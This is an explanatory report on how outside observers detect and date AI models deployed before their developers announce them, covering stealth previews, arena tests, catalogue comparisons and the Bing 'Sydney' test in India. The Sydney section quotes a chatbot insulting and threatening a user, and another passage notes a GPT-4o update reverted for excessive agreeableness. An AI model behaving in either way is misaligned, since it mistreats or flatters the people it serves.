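# Detecting AI capabilities deployed without announcement

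## What counts as an unannounced deployment

An unannounced deployment is a model or capability that people outside the developer can use before the developer has publicly said that it exists and who made it. Companies that build large language models usually introduce a new one in a blog post that gives its name, price and scores on standard tests. People outside the company may have used the model for days or weeks before that post, under a codename, inside another company's product, or under the name of an older model. The date of the post, which most people take as the release date, can therefore be later than the date the model was first available.

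"Released" can refer to at least three dates. The first-access date (f) is the earliest day someone outside the developer could use the model. The outside detection date (d) is the day an outside observer first publicly reported the model. The announcement date (a) is the day the developer publicly named the model as its own. The detection lag is d − f, and the whole unannounced period is a − f. An observer has told the public something early only if d comes before a.

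Quasar Alpha, an anonymous model, shows how hard it can be to date an unannounced deployment. It appeared on OpenRouter, which gives access to many developers' models through one interface. OpenRouter's catalogue record, *Quasar Alpha* (2025), gives a creation date of 2 April 2025. OpenRouter told its users about the model a day later, in *“Stealth” model* (2025), and called it a prerelease from a lab that it did not name. Within days, Kilo's *Quasar Alpha*, a post by a coding-tool company, presented evidence that the model came from OpenAI, such as the format of the identifiers it attached to its tool calls. Dewflow AI's *Mystery Solved* (2025) records that the model was identified as part of the GPT-4.1 family on 14 April, when OpenAI made its announcement. The unannounced period is eleven or twelve days, depending on which OpenRouter date is used. Even 2 April is only the latest possible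 date for first access, since OpenAI could have let a few partners in earlier without leaving any public trace.

A deployment remains unannounced until the developer confirms that the model is its own, even if a catalogue already lists the model as released or the developer has promised a future model. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page says "Released Aug 20, 2026", six days before the Chinese company Z.ai claimed that model. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had already told the public to expect its GLM-5 around the Spring Festival of 2026 when an anonymous model named Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February, according to an essay titled *GLM-5*. The announcement date is 11 February, when, according to a news report on LexisNexis, Zhipu confirmed that Pony Alpha was part of GLM-5.

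### The basic terms

An endpoint is an address where software sends prompts and receives a model's answers. Customers see the endpoint's name and the answers, but they have to take on trust which model produced them. A model aggregator, such as OpenRouter, puts many developers' endpoints behind one interface, so a programmer can switch models by changing one line of code. A stealth model is a model offered publicly under a codename, with its developer's name withheld. OpenRouter has a formal programme for stealth models, and its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) describes them as anonymous, free and available for a limited time.

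An arena is a site that ranks models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to its *FAQ*, it turns votes into scores with the Elo system from chess and shows the models' names only after the vote.

Models process text as tokens rather than letters or words. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* defines a token as the basic unit of text for a model. A common short word is often one token, and a rare long one several. The fixed program that splits text into tokens, called the tokenizer, differs between model families, so the same paragraph can be 210 tokens for one model and 230 for another. Endpoints generally report the token count because they bill by it. The context window is the most tokens a model can process at once, which is 200,000 for Pony Alpha and about a million for Quasar Alpha.

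A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Open weights are weights that anyone may download and run, and the developer cannot take them back after release. A fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's settings, token counts or answers that helps an observer recognise the model. Attribution is a judgement, with a stated confidence, about which model an endpoint runs and who developed it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) treats "cannot attribute" as a proper result of an investigation.

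### Six kinds of deployment, and one boundary

What the public does not know differs from case to case, and so does the work of finding it out.

- Codenamed public preview: on 3 November 2026 OpenRouter's *Stealth* catalogue gained Crouton Alpha, a free model whose provider had chosen to remain anonymous.
- Test limited to one country or language: Microsoft tried out a Bing chatbot codenamed Sydney on users in India before it presented the new Bing to the world in February 2023.
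- Weights uploaded without a statement: in March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V3-0324 model on the sharing site Hugging Face with an empty description page.
- Silent change, that is, a replacement or update of the model behind an existing product name, made without notice: OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 came close to this, and the newsletter *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models* reports that OpenAI reverted it because the model had become excessively agreeable, then promised more proactive communication about updates.
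- Branded product built on an undisclosed model: for five weeks in early 2023 the new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced.
- Access for selected partners: companies such as Duolingo and Stripe were building on GPT-4 before its announcement in March 2023.

A codenamed preview is detected almost immediately because the platform itself advertises the model, but identifying its developer takes longer. When a developer silently changes an existing product, outsiders know whose product it is but not that it has changed. These changes are harder to detect because one product name can cover several models. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) covers one example, the router in GPT-5, which sends each request to one of several models. A user can therefore get different answers on two days even when no new model is involved. Xi adds a commercial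 variant in which the provider of a free, advertising-funded tool declares a premium model but serves a cheaper one when demand is high.

A model counts as deployed if people outside the developer can use it. A model that only the developer's own staff can use does not count, however capable it is. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, but the general public could not prompt it until the Bing launch, and probing public endpoints before then would not have revealed it. A search of public endpoints that finds nothing new is therefore no evidence about what a company runs in-house. Partner access counts as deployment, but an observer will normally learn of it only when a partner talks about it or the developer describes it later.

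Whether a model is "unreleased" is a poor test of whether it has been deployed. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, counted a model as unreleased if its weights were not open and no public API (an interface through which other software can use the model) or service offered it (quoted in Willison 2024). Under that rule, the arena's voters could be using a model that still counted as unreleased. A definition based on access avoids this problem.

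### What an observer has to find out

Anyone who suspects an unannounced deployment has to establish whether something new is there, whose it is, what it can do, and when it became available. Each question requires different evidence, and some answers may be well supported while others are guesses.

The stealth model Union Alpha shows that a deployment can be public while the model's abilities and maker remain unclear. OpenRouter advertised it on 16 September 2026, so its existence and date were known from the start. OpenRouter described "frontier-level performance", but, as the Chinese outlet AI前线 pointed out in *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*, the listing had no benchmark results to support the phrase, and users' own tests ranged from praise of its intelligence to complaints that it was extremely slow. Users guessed that it came from OpenAI or belonged to Z.ai's GLM series. A later copy of OpenRouter's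 *Stealth* catalogue lists it as Pareto, a model by a company called Unbiased. Wrongly crediting the model to OpenAI would not have invalidated a careful measurement of its coding ability.

### Why developers do it

Platforms most often say they withhold a developer's name to get feedback unaffected by brand expectations. Alex Atallah, co-founder of OpenRouter, has said that the platform and the lab wanted to see how people would use and rate Quasar Alpha without knowing who had made it, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark). This is a sensible aim, because users give a model from a famous developer second chances and may never try one from an unfamiliar developer. But users can soon find out who made a model. Kilo had evidence pointing to OpenAI within days, and Pony Alpha identified itself as GLM under certain prompts. The argument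 is weaker still in an arena, because LMArena hides every model's name until the vote. A codename there does little to make the vote fairer, but it keeps the model's existence and ownership quiet while the developer compares variants.

Large-scale testing is a more practical motive. *GLM-5* reports that Pony Alpha processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day, and few companies could generate that much traffic internally. Z.ai used Ox Alpha to run a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy public load for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*. A free preview under the company's own name would presumably have drawn traffic too, so load testing explains the free access better than the anonymity. With a codename, an outage or a week of poor performance does less damage to the company's brand, because nobody knows the model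 is its own. Developers also get data. OpenRouter says openly that access is free in exchange for users' content, and GeekPark notes that usage during the free period helps a company decide whom to sell to and what to charge.

Developers may also release a model anonymously for publicity. In the spring of 2026, a video model called HappyHorse, with no company's name on it, reached first place in a public video arena, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. After several days of discussion, Alibaba confirmed that it had made the model. GeekPark argues that anonymity on the right platform is a form of marketing, especially for Chinese companies that foreign developers have heard of but never tried. This motive conflicts with the first, because people drawn in by a mystery are unlikely to be neutral testers.

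The last advantage is that a developer can withdraw a model quietly. OpenRouter may remove a stealth model at any time, at the provider's request, "with or without notice", so a model that disappoints can be removed before anyone has linked it to a company. Bloomberg's *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* suggests that ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba, which all launched models in 2026 without at first claiming them, may have wanted this freedom to experiment. In an arena, developers enter as many variants as they need. LMArena adds a variant to its leaderboard only if the company has chosen to release it and it meets the site's policy, so variants that fail leave no public score under the developer's name.

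### What users and critics object to

The most concrete objection concerns data. OpenRouter normally shows how each provider handles prompts and, according to its documentation, lets users exclude providers that may train on them. Users of a stealth model can read its data policy but, without knowing which company is behind the model, cannot judge whether that company is likely to follow it. Policies change from one preview to the next. Both OpenRouter and the lab logged all prompts sent to Quasar Alpha. A week later, only the lab logged prompts sent to Optimus Alpha, according to OpenRouter's *Stealth model Optimus Alpha* (2025). By July 2025, the creator of Cypher Alpha reserved the right to train on prompts. Two platforms can also describe the same model differently. GeekPark found OpenRouter stating that Ox Alpha's provider retained prompts, while the coding tool OpenCode emphasised zero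 retention.

OpenRouter does put clear warnings on the listings, and nobody has to use a free preview. It forbids users to submit health or financial information, gives providers only a scrambled identifier for each user, and promises to bar providers by contract from identifying users. But these rules came together late. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks companies' terms, dates the first reference to a separate stealth agreement in OpenRouter's general terms to 7 July 2026, fifteen months after Quasar Alpha.

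Missing safety documentation is harder to excuse. Union Alpha came with no information about its developer, size, training method or test results, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had checked it for dangerous abilities. A developer can answer that it can shut down a hosted preview at once, which it cannot do with open weights. Z.ai's conduct fits that distinction. It had anonymously offered the public a close relative of GLM-5.3, but it withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 itself because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer's answer would be stronger if outsiders were free to check the models themselves, but OpenRouter's stealth agreement bars users from reverse engineering them and from spreading "confidential technical information" about their performance. The agreement does not explain how much ordinary testing that phrase covers.

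Critics also ask who is accountable when a stealth model causes problems. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) openly attributed Cypher Alpha to "Cypher Labs, a fictional provider", which left users with no developer to contact. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, made a related complaint that nobody knew whose servers Ox Alpha ran on. OpenRouter did know, since it deals with these providers and can hold them to a contract. But OpenRouter is an intermediary that disclaims being the model's developer, owner or provider, so this arrangement offers little to a business that must vet its suppliers. GeekPark cites a developer who observed that the model may be gone by the time a company finishes its compliance review.

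All of this criticism is about codenamed previews, where users know the model's name is being withheld and can choose not to use it. Users don't get that choice when a familiar product changes overnight or a "premium" assistant switches to a cheaper model at busy hours.

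## Where to look for models nobody has announced

The simplest way to notice an unannounced model is to keep dated copies of public model lists and compare each copy with the last. Companies publish these lists for their customers, and often have to add a new model to one before outsiders can use it. The work has five steps.

1. List the places where a new model could appear.
2. Record the state of each place at fixed intervals, with the time of each record.
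3. Compare each record with the previous one, and note every entry that has appeared, disappeared or changed.
4. Discard changes with an ordinary explanation, such as a price cut, a corrected error or a version that the developer has already announced.
5. Archive whatever remains at once, before testing it or writing about it.

The interval in the second step limits what an observer can catch. If an entry stays up for L hours and the observer records the list every T hours, the chance of catching it is L/T when L is shorter than T. For an entry that is up for two hours, daily records have a one in twelve chance of catching it, while hourly records always catch it. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026) describes three test versions of an image model that appeared briefly in OpenAI's API in October 2026. The interval also limits how precisely an observer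 can date a model's appearance, which falls between the last record without it and the first record with it.

### Model catalogues

An aggregator's catalogue is the best place to start, because each entry should lead to an endpoint that the observer can test. Xi counted 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue as of August 2026, and software can fetch the whole list with one request. According to OpenRouter's *List all models and their properties*, each record contains an identifier, creation time, context window, price, tokenizer type and, where they exist, an expiry date and Hugging Face address.

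Two settings can distort the comparison. The standard request returns only models that produce text, so finding image or video models requires requesting every output type. A later version of OpenRouter's documentation also describes fetching the list in portions, of 500 models by default, and a program that reads only the first portion will report the rest as removed. The same version describes options to sort models by age or receive them as a news feed. The feed makes additions easy to spot, but detecting changes and removals requires full copies of the list.

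Comparing two copies shows which entries were added (identifier only in the newer copy), removed (identifier only in the older copy) or changed (identifier in both, with different values). The table below compares copies from 19 and 21 August 2026. The first row is the real Ox Alpha entry as OpenRouter published it, and the other rows are invented examples of routine changes.

| Identifier | 19 August | 21 August | Decision |
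|---|---|---|---|
| stealth/ox-alpha | absent | free; context window 1,048,576; maximum output 131,072; maker withheld | keep |
| maker-a/model-1 | context window 131,072 | context window 262,144 | discard: the platform's log reports a corrected error |
| maker-a/model-1-fast | absent | same model at a higher speed and price | discard: maker A has announced it |
| maker-b/model-2 | expiry date 20 August | absent | discard: planned removal |

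Only Ox Alpha remains. The observer looks for a developer who has claimed it, finds none, and sends it a short prompt. If the model responds, it is an unannounced deployment.

The second row has a real counterpart. On 15 May 2026, OpenRouter's *Changelog* recorded a fix to an error that had made the catalogue understate some context windows, including that of a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Comparing the catalogue before and after that date would show larger context windows even though the models had not changed. The changelog appears daily and also covers new models, so checking it removes many false alarms.

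Developers' own model lists are also worth recording because they leave little doubt about whose a model is. OpenAI's *Models* describes records that include an identifier, a creation time and the organisation that owns the model, but no price or context window, so they reveal less about what a model is like than an aggregator's records do. When Aurora later appeared in an arena, anyone who had seen the name in OpenAI's API already had good reason to connect it with OpenAI.

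### Arenas

A model can appear in an arena before it appears in a catalogue, because developers use arenas to decide what to release. Arena, formerly LMArena, explains how it handles unreleased models in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026. It adds each model under a unique anonymous label and keeps it open to votes until its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the results privately to the developer and removes the model. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes.

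A label is normally removed when a test ends, so its disappearance doesn't mean the model failed. If the developer never releases the model, the only public traces may be notes and screenshots from people who happened to come across it.

Voters encounter these models by chance. Arena puts at least one public model in every battle (a single comparison of two answers) and reserves at least a fifth of battles for public models alone, so anonymous models can appear in at most four battles out of five. If one label appears in 1% of battles, an observer has to vote in 299 battles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After 100 battles, the chance of having missed it is still 37%. The odds are somewhat better in a model's first days, because Arena shows new models more often to gather votes quickly.

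The usual false alarm is mistaking several labels for several forthcoming products. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, developers may enter as many variants as the site has capacity for, so ten new labels may be ten settings of one model, nine of which the developer will drop. Even public names can mislead. On 1 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* listed "claude-sonnet-5.5-xhigh" as a new addition, but the suffix appears to denote a level of effort. An observer can check an unfamiliar name against that log before treating it as new.

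Arena also passes conversations with unreleased models to the models' developers. An observer who types a private test question into an arena may be giving it to the company they are trying to test.

### The gpt2-chatbot case

The best-known arena find is gpt2-chatbot, a model that appeared in Chatbot Arena in April 2024 with no documentation and no named developer. Accounts of its first day differ, and a dated copy of the arena's menu would have settled the matter. Landymore's *Mystery Deepens as Super Powerful AI Appears, Then Disappears* placed the discovery over the weekend of 27 and 28 April. VentureBeat reported that the model had surfaced on the day of its own article, which it updated on 30 April. Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024), published on 2 May, put the appearance roughly a week earlier.

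Users of the arena noticed the model and posted about it online. On 29 April the programmer Simon Willison described it in a blog post, *My notes on gpt2-chatbot* (Willison, 2024). He found its answers comparable to those of GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, and sometimes better. When he asked it about himself and about past speakers at a software conference, it seemed to give more specific details and invent fewer of them than earlier models had. He inferred that it was a stealth preview of a model with more knowledge built in.

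Others tried to work out who had made the model. The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* cited signs that it used OpenAI's tokenizer, along with strong results on coding tasks. Testers told Axios that its answers suggested it had been trained on OpenAI's models or in a similar way. That was weaker evidence, because a rival can train on text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2", which encouraged the speculation without confirming anything.

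There was little evidence of how capable gpt2-chatbot was. Users who selected it directly could send it only eight queries a day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts*. Some people nevertheless guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, judged it roughly as capable as GPT-4, and Ars Technica concluded that it was probably not GPT-5. Willison complained to Ars Technica that the whole internet was running "non-scientific 'vibe checks' in parallel".

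LMSYS withdrew the model on Tuesday 30 April, citing unexpectedly high traffic and limited capacity. In the same statement, it said it had worked with several developers to offer unreleased models for preview testing, and gave gpt2-chatbot as an example. It did not name the developer, which was consistent with its March policy allowing anonymous tests (LMSYS, 2024). On 1 May, Altman told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5.

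By 8 May the model was back under a new name that began "im-also-a-good". Users could no longer pick it from a menu and met it only in random battles. Someone who exceeded the usage limit received an error message containing details of OpenAI's platform. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, took this as confirmation that the model was OpenAI's. The message was strong evidence of where the model ran, but OpenAI had not yet acknowledged the model. On 13 May, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and William Fedus, one of its researchers, wrote on X that the company had been testing a version in the arena under the newer name.

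Fedus's post shows that the public could use a version of GPT-4o at least five days before its announcement. If the original gpt2-chatbot was an earlier version of the same model, as most observers assumed, the unannounced period was about two weeks. Observers could see in the arena that there was a new model, and they correctly identified its developer within days. They had to guess which of OpenAI's future products it would become, and their guesses were mostly wrong.

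### Open-weight repositories

Hugging Face and similar sites give the firmest evidence when a developer uploads a model's weights before announcing it, as DeepSeek did with V3-0324. Anyone can then download the model and see which account uploaded it. These sites give no early warning of models that begin as hosted previews. For example, Z.ai released the weights behind Ox Alpha only when it acknowledged the model as its own.

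Model-hosting sites also attract imitations, because anyone can create a repository under any name. During Ox Alpha's anonymous week, one user set up a Hugging Face repository titled *Ox Alpha — Quantized GGUF · Placeholder*, which held no weights and included a statement that it had no connection with the developer. Another repository, called "ox-alpha", described the model as an internal experiment that had become public before any formal announcement. Its specifications were copied from OpenRouter's listing, and it named no creator. A program searching for "ox alpha" would have reported both repositories.

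An observer can remove most of these by checking whether the uploading account belongs to a known developer and whether the repository holds weight files of a plausible size. According to Xi, the model behind Ox Alpha has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 320 gigabytes, so a repository with a description but no large files cannot contain it.

### Names in products, code and cloud lists

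Developers have to prepare their apps, websites and documentation before a launch, and this can reveal the name of a new model. In May 2026, for example, TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported that some users had temporarily seen a model called "Mythos 1" in the interface, labelled "claude-mythos-1-preview". Anthropic had been giving selected organisations a powerful model called Claude Mythos Preview since early April. The report, *Anthropic prepares Mythos 1 for Claude Code and Claude Security*, also describes new text in the source code that referred to access to Mythos in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in Claude Security. It appeared on or after 22 May, because a copy on longform.social includes an Anthropic post with that date.

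*Anthropic prepares Claude Mythos for rollout in Claude Code and Claude Security*, from the trade site Itdaily, repeated the sighting and credited TestingCatalog, so the two articles count as one observation. Neither reports that anyone got an answer from the model under that label.

In June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable as a version for general use with limits on what users can do. TestingCatalog had been right that Anthropic was preparing a wider release, but the product was not called "Mythos 1". Most people could now use Fable but not Mythos 5, which Anthropic still planned to make more widely available through a programme for trusted users.

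In the autumn of 2026, several reports wrongly suggested that Anthropic was about to release a "5.5" model. *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线* (梦瑶, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that developers had found "Fable 5.5" listed as generally available in the model catalogue for one region of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The entry then disappeared, and nobody had confirmed that customers could call the model. On 2 November, *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (爱范儿, 2026) reported that the name "Claude Mythos 5.5" appeared in the source code of Anthropic's website. A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

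The "5.5" entries may have been provisional names for 5.2, traces of a later model, mistakes or forgeries. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an Opus 5.5 and a Sonnet 5.5, so the company used the number, but for other models. The same 爱范儿 article reported the name GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI released a model under that name that month. A leaked name can therefore be exactly right, but an observer can't know this in advance.

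A model name found in code is weaker evidence than an endpoint that answers. The name shows only that somebody typed it. The model may not exist yet, may exist only inside the company, or may reach the public under another name. An answering endpoint shows that outsiders can use something now. An observer can ask it questions, count tokens and compare the results with those of known models to help work out who made it, but still has to check that it is not an old model under a new name. A name without an endpoint belongs on a watch list, with no first-access date.

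Some model names in code are stronger evidence than others. QbitAI's article also covered a change made on 16 October 2026 to a public code repository for one of Microsoft's database tools. Microsoft had made the unannounced "gpt-6.1-terra" the default judge in 18 test configurations. GPT-6.1 Sol would do the programming tasks and Terra would grade them, with medium reasoning effort and a time limit of ten minutes. Such specific settings suggest that somebody at Microsoft could already call the model, which would indicate partner access, though only a successful call would prove it.

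Cloud providers' model lists come between code and catalogues. An entry usually means the provider is preparing to sell the model, but customers may not be able to call it yet. Because lists can differ by region, an observer who records only one region may miss a model listed in another.

Documentation and price pages tend to give less warning, since companies mostly write them for the launch, but they can reveal changes to existing products. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 mentions in one line that Claude Security now runs on that model. An observer who keeps copies of such pages can date the replacement. Most edits are corrections or rewording, and even a technical change may not involve a new model. For instance, OpenRouter's changelog records technical changes to its interface, such as additions to the list of provider names, which may reflect a new host for an old model.

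### Forums and search engines

Users often notice a new model before journalists do, and they may be the only source when no public list has changed. But their posts mix sightings with guesses. *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, drifted into complaints about Google's search results and hopes for an OpenAI search engine. Posts are most useful for showing an observer where to look, and the observer then records the endpoint or page directly. Multiple posts that repeat the same screenshot count as one sighting. Forums in other languages can carry news that English-speaking observers would otherwise miss.

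Searching for a codename can be risky as well as misleading. *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026), by the security company Netcraft, counted 80 new web domains containing the model's name between 20 August, when the model appeared, and 26 August, when Z.ai claimed it. Some offered chat pages that passed users' questions to the free model and could record everything typed. On 26 August, before the claim, one of them was Google's first result for the name. The pages stopped working when the anonymous listing closed, so Netcraft concluded that they were not connected to the developer. Observers should therefore use a stealth model only through the platform that lists it.

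### Why archiving has to come first

The evidence often disappears within days, and the model's official launch may remove it. OpenRouter delisted Ox Alpha after Z.ai claimed it. Platforms also rewrite old pages. 极客公园 noted that OpenRouter's pages for Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha now state which models they turned out to be. These edits help readers identify the models but hide what users could have known in the first week.

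Specifications change too. Ox Alpha's preview had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, and the released model has one of 1,310,720. Xi ran into this problem when checking whether the launch records of codenamed models matched the models later revealed. Xi first compared the records with the models listed at the time of the check, and only one of seven matched exactly. When Xi instead used the official specifications from each model's launch, five of seven matched. Xi left out another model, Sonoma Sky Alpha, because nobody had archived an independent record of its specifications.

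To archive a listing, the observer should save the raw data that the catalogue or endpoint returned, since a screenshot leaves out most fields and is easy to fake. Public pages should also be saved to the Internet Archive, which adds a date that the observer does not control. The Internet Archive can't capture a model menu behind a login, so the observer needs screenshots or a recording of it, and ideally a second person who can see the same menu.

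Xi also recommends publishing a hash of any conclusion before the developer reveals the answer. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and a standard method such as SHA-256 gives a different string if even one character of the file changes. An observer who posts the hash publicly with a reliable timestamp can later prove that the file existed at that time, without having revealed its contents. The independent copy still matters because a forged screenshot can be hashed too, so the hash does not prove that the contents were true.

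Measurements from 23 August 2026 pointed to Z.ai as the developer of Ox Alpha three days before the company confirmed it. Xi had deposited no separate public prediction that day, however, and acknowledges that dated files kept by the author are weaker proof. For Big Pickle, which had been anonymous for more than eight months, Xi deposited a written prediction on 24 August, while the developer was still unknown.

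## Finding deployments in other languages and countries

Catalogues and arenas list models that people almost anywhere can use. But a developer can test a model on users in one country, or mention an update only in a local chat group, without changing any public list. Observers then have to look for traces in support forums, app stores, group chats and regulators' notices, often in a language they don't read. Traces can also be missed when language is not a barrier. When Microsoft tested a chatbot in India in 2022, a user complained about it on Microsoft's own website, apparently in English, and almost nobody noticed for three months.

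### The Sydney test in India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India called Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that "Sidney", an AI chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, was misbehaving. The chatbot had turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot, and had replied "You are irrelevant and doomed" when Gupta threatened to report it (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user asked Microsoft to fix the bot or remove it. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the customer service representative who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

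Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days, users in the United States were posting conversations in which it called itself Sydney, argued with them and, in one case, declared its love. On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of web services, tweeted that Sydney had run "in several markets for a year with no one complaining". When asked which markets, he said mainly India and Indonesia.

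Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's complaint on Mastodon on 20 February, and Simon Willison shared it on his blog the same day. A Twitter user then spread the find, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and it reached Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry. Marcus wrote in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* that he first suspected a hoax, but then traced the link to Microsoft's website and found a similar complaint there from 5 December. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

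From 23 November to 20 February is 89 days. Microsoft presented the new Bing 76 days into that period, so anyone who understood the complaint could have reported the chatbot almost eleven weeks before the presentation.

The 89 days measure how long Gupta's public report of the chatbot, made on 23 November, took to reach somebody who saw why it mattered. They are not a detection lag, because Gupta, an outsider, had already found the chatbot by then.

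The complaint was probably genuine. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* found no revisions to the original posts in the forum's edit history, so nobody rewrote an old complaint after the February headlines. Gupta may still have copied the chatbot's answers inaccurately, and Mollman could not confirm them independently. But they closely resemble answers that other people received three months later, which Gupta could not have known about.

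### Which model Gupta was talking to

The complaint shows that someone in India could use a Bing chatbot called Sidney by 23 November 2022, but not which model produced the answers. In February 2023 Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Parakhin described a series of gradual changes, from a model called Turing-Megatron to the best one OpenAI had produced. So the name covered several models, some much weaker than the one behind the new Bing.

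Outsiders had written about the chatbot long before Gupta did. techyes' *Microsoft bing sydney chatbot history ai* says that Bing users in India and China spotted it in the first half of 2021. On 23 July 2021 TheShaunSaw started a thread about it on another Microsoft forum, *New experimental AI-Powered chatbot on Bing*, but could no longer find the chatbot four days later. In August another user could reach it only in a private browser window, and in September a third posted a working web address for it. One user wrote in October that it worked only in certain regions, and another disagreed in November. Someone who checked once, from one browser, could easily have concluded that the chatbot did not exist.

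Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. GeekWire noted that many people had already assumed this. It remained unclear for another fifteen months whether anyone in India had used GPT-4 before February.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test had included GPT-4. He also said that Microsoft had not obtained approval from the deployment safety board, a joint committee of the two companies. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its denial. The spokesman said that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4, according to the corrected article (Roose, 2024). A flight is a trial on a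 limited share of users. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand.

This still does not establish which model Gupta was using. Microsoft gave no dates for the flight and did not connect it with the complaint. The hostile tone resembles that of the February chatbot, which is some evidence for GPT-4, but different models given similar instructions can behave alike. If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, the public had access to it at least 111 days before its announcement. If not, the flight still gave some people early access, but no outsider has established when.

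The NZ Herald published the New York Times article before the correction, so its copy still contains only Microsoft's mistaken denial. An observer who relies on a reprint should look for the latest version of the original. The denial also shows that a company may not know what its own product ran, since the spokesman said the flight came to light "after more research".

Some of the people responsible for oversight were poorly informed too. Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. OpenAI's directors were not briefed either. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a 2026 New Yorker article in which an employee took a board member aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, described the episode in court in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting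 OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable safety procedures before its technology became more powerful.

### Language or attention

Language does not explain the delay. Press accounts quote both the complaint and the Microsoft representative's reply in English, and the 2021 thread was also in English. Readers had no reason to care in November 2022, because "Sydney" meant nothing to them and Microsoft had not yet presented a chatbot they could connect to the complaint. Gupta also spelled the name "Sidney", so an exact search for "Sydney" would have missed the title.

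Language may have mattered more in Indonesia. Parakhin named it as one of the main test markets, yet none of the press accounts quotes a complaint from there. Indonesian users may have had no trouble with the chatbot, or they may have complained in Indonesian where no English-speaking journalist looked.

The forum is no longer online, but a 2025 update to *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to an archived copy. Without that copy, the main evidence would now be second-hand.

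### DeepSeek's quiet releases

The Chinese company DeepSeek often publishes its first notices in Chinese, but English coverage follows within hours. DeepSeek uploaded the weights of V3-0324 without a statement on 24 March 2025. Willison wrote about the model in English the same day, and DeepSeek published a release note on 25 March.

DeepSeek announced its next two releases first on WeChat, China's main messaging app. On 28 May 2025 it told a WeChat user group that its reasoning model R1 had received a "minor trial upgrade". Bloomberg reported the message in English that day, and the weights of the new version, R1-0528, appeared on Hugging Face within hours. Although DeepSeek called the upgrade minor, it reported that accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 70% to 87.5%. On 19 August DeepSeek announced V3.1, with a context window of 128,000 tokens,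 in another group message. Bloomberg again reported it the same day, two days before DeepSeek published its full release note.

It is debatable whether a group message counts as a public announcement, because a WeChat group has at most 500 members and outsiders cannot search it. V3.1 was unannounced for two days if only the formal release note counts, and never unannounced if the message does, so an observer should record both dates. It is also hard to establish who first reported such a message, because the original is in a closed group and the public sees only screenshots.

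In February 2026 DeepSeek tested a longer context window in its app and website. Chinese users noticed around the 11th that both could handle about a million tokens, while the API was still limited to 128,000. Chinese media covered the change at once, and English reports followed within days. In April DeepSeek released V4, which has a context window of a million tokens. The app's users had probably been trying an early form of V4, though the matching context window doesn't prove it.

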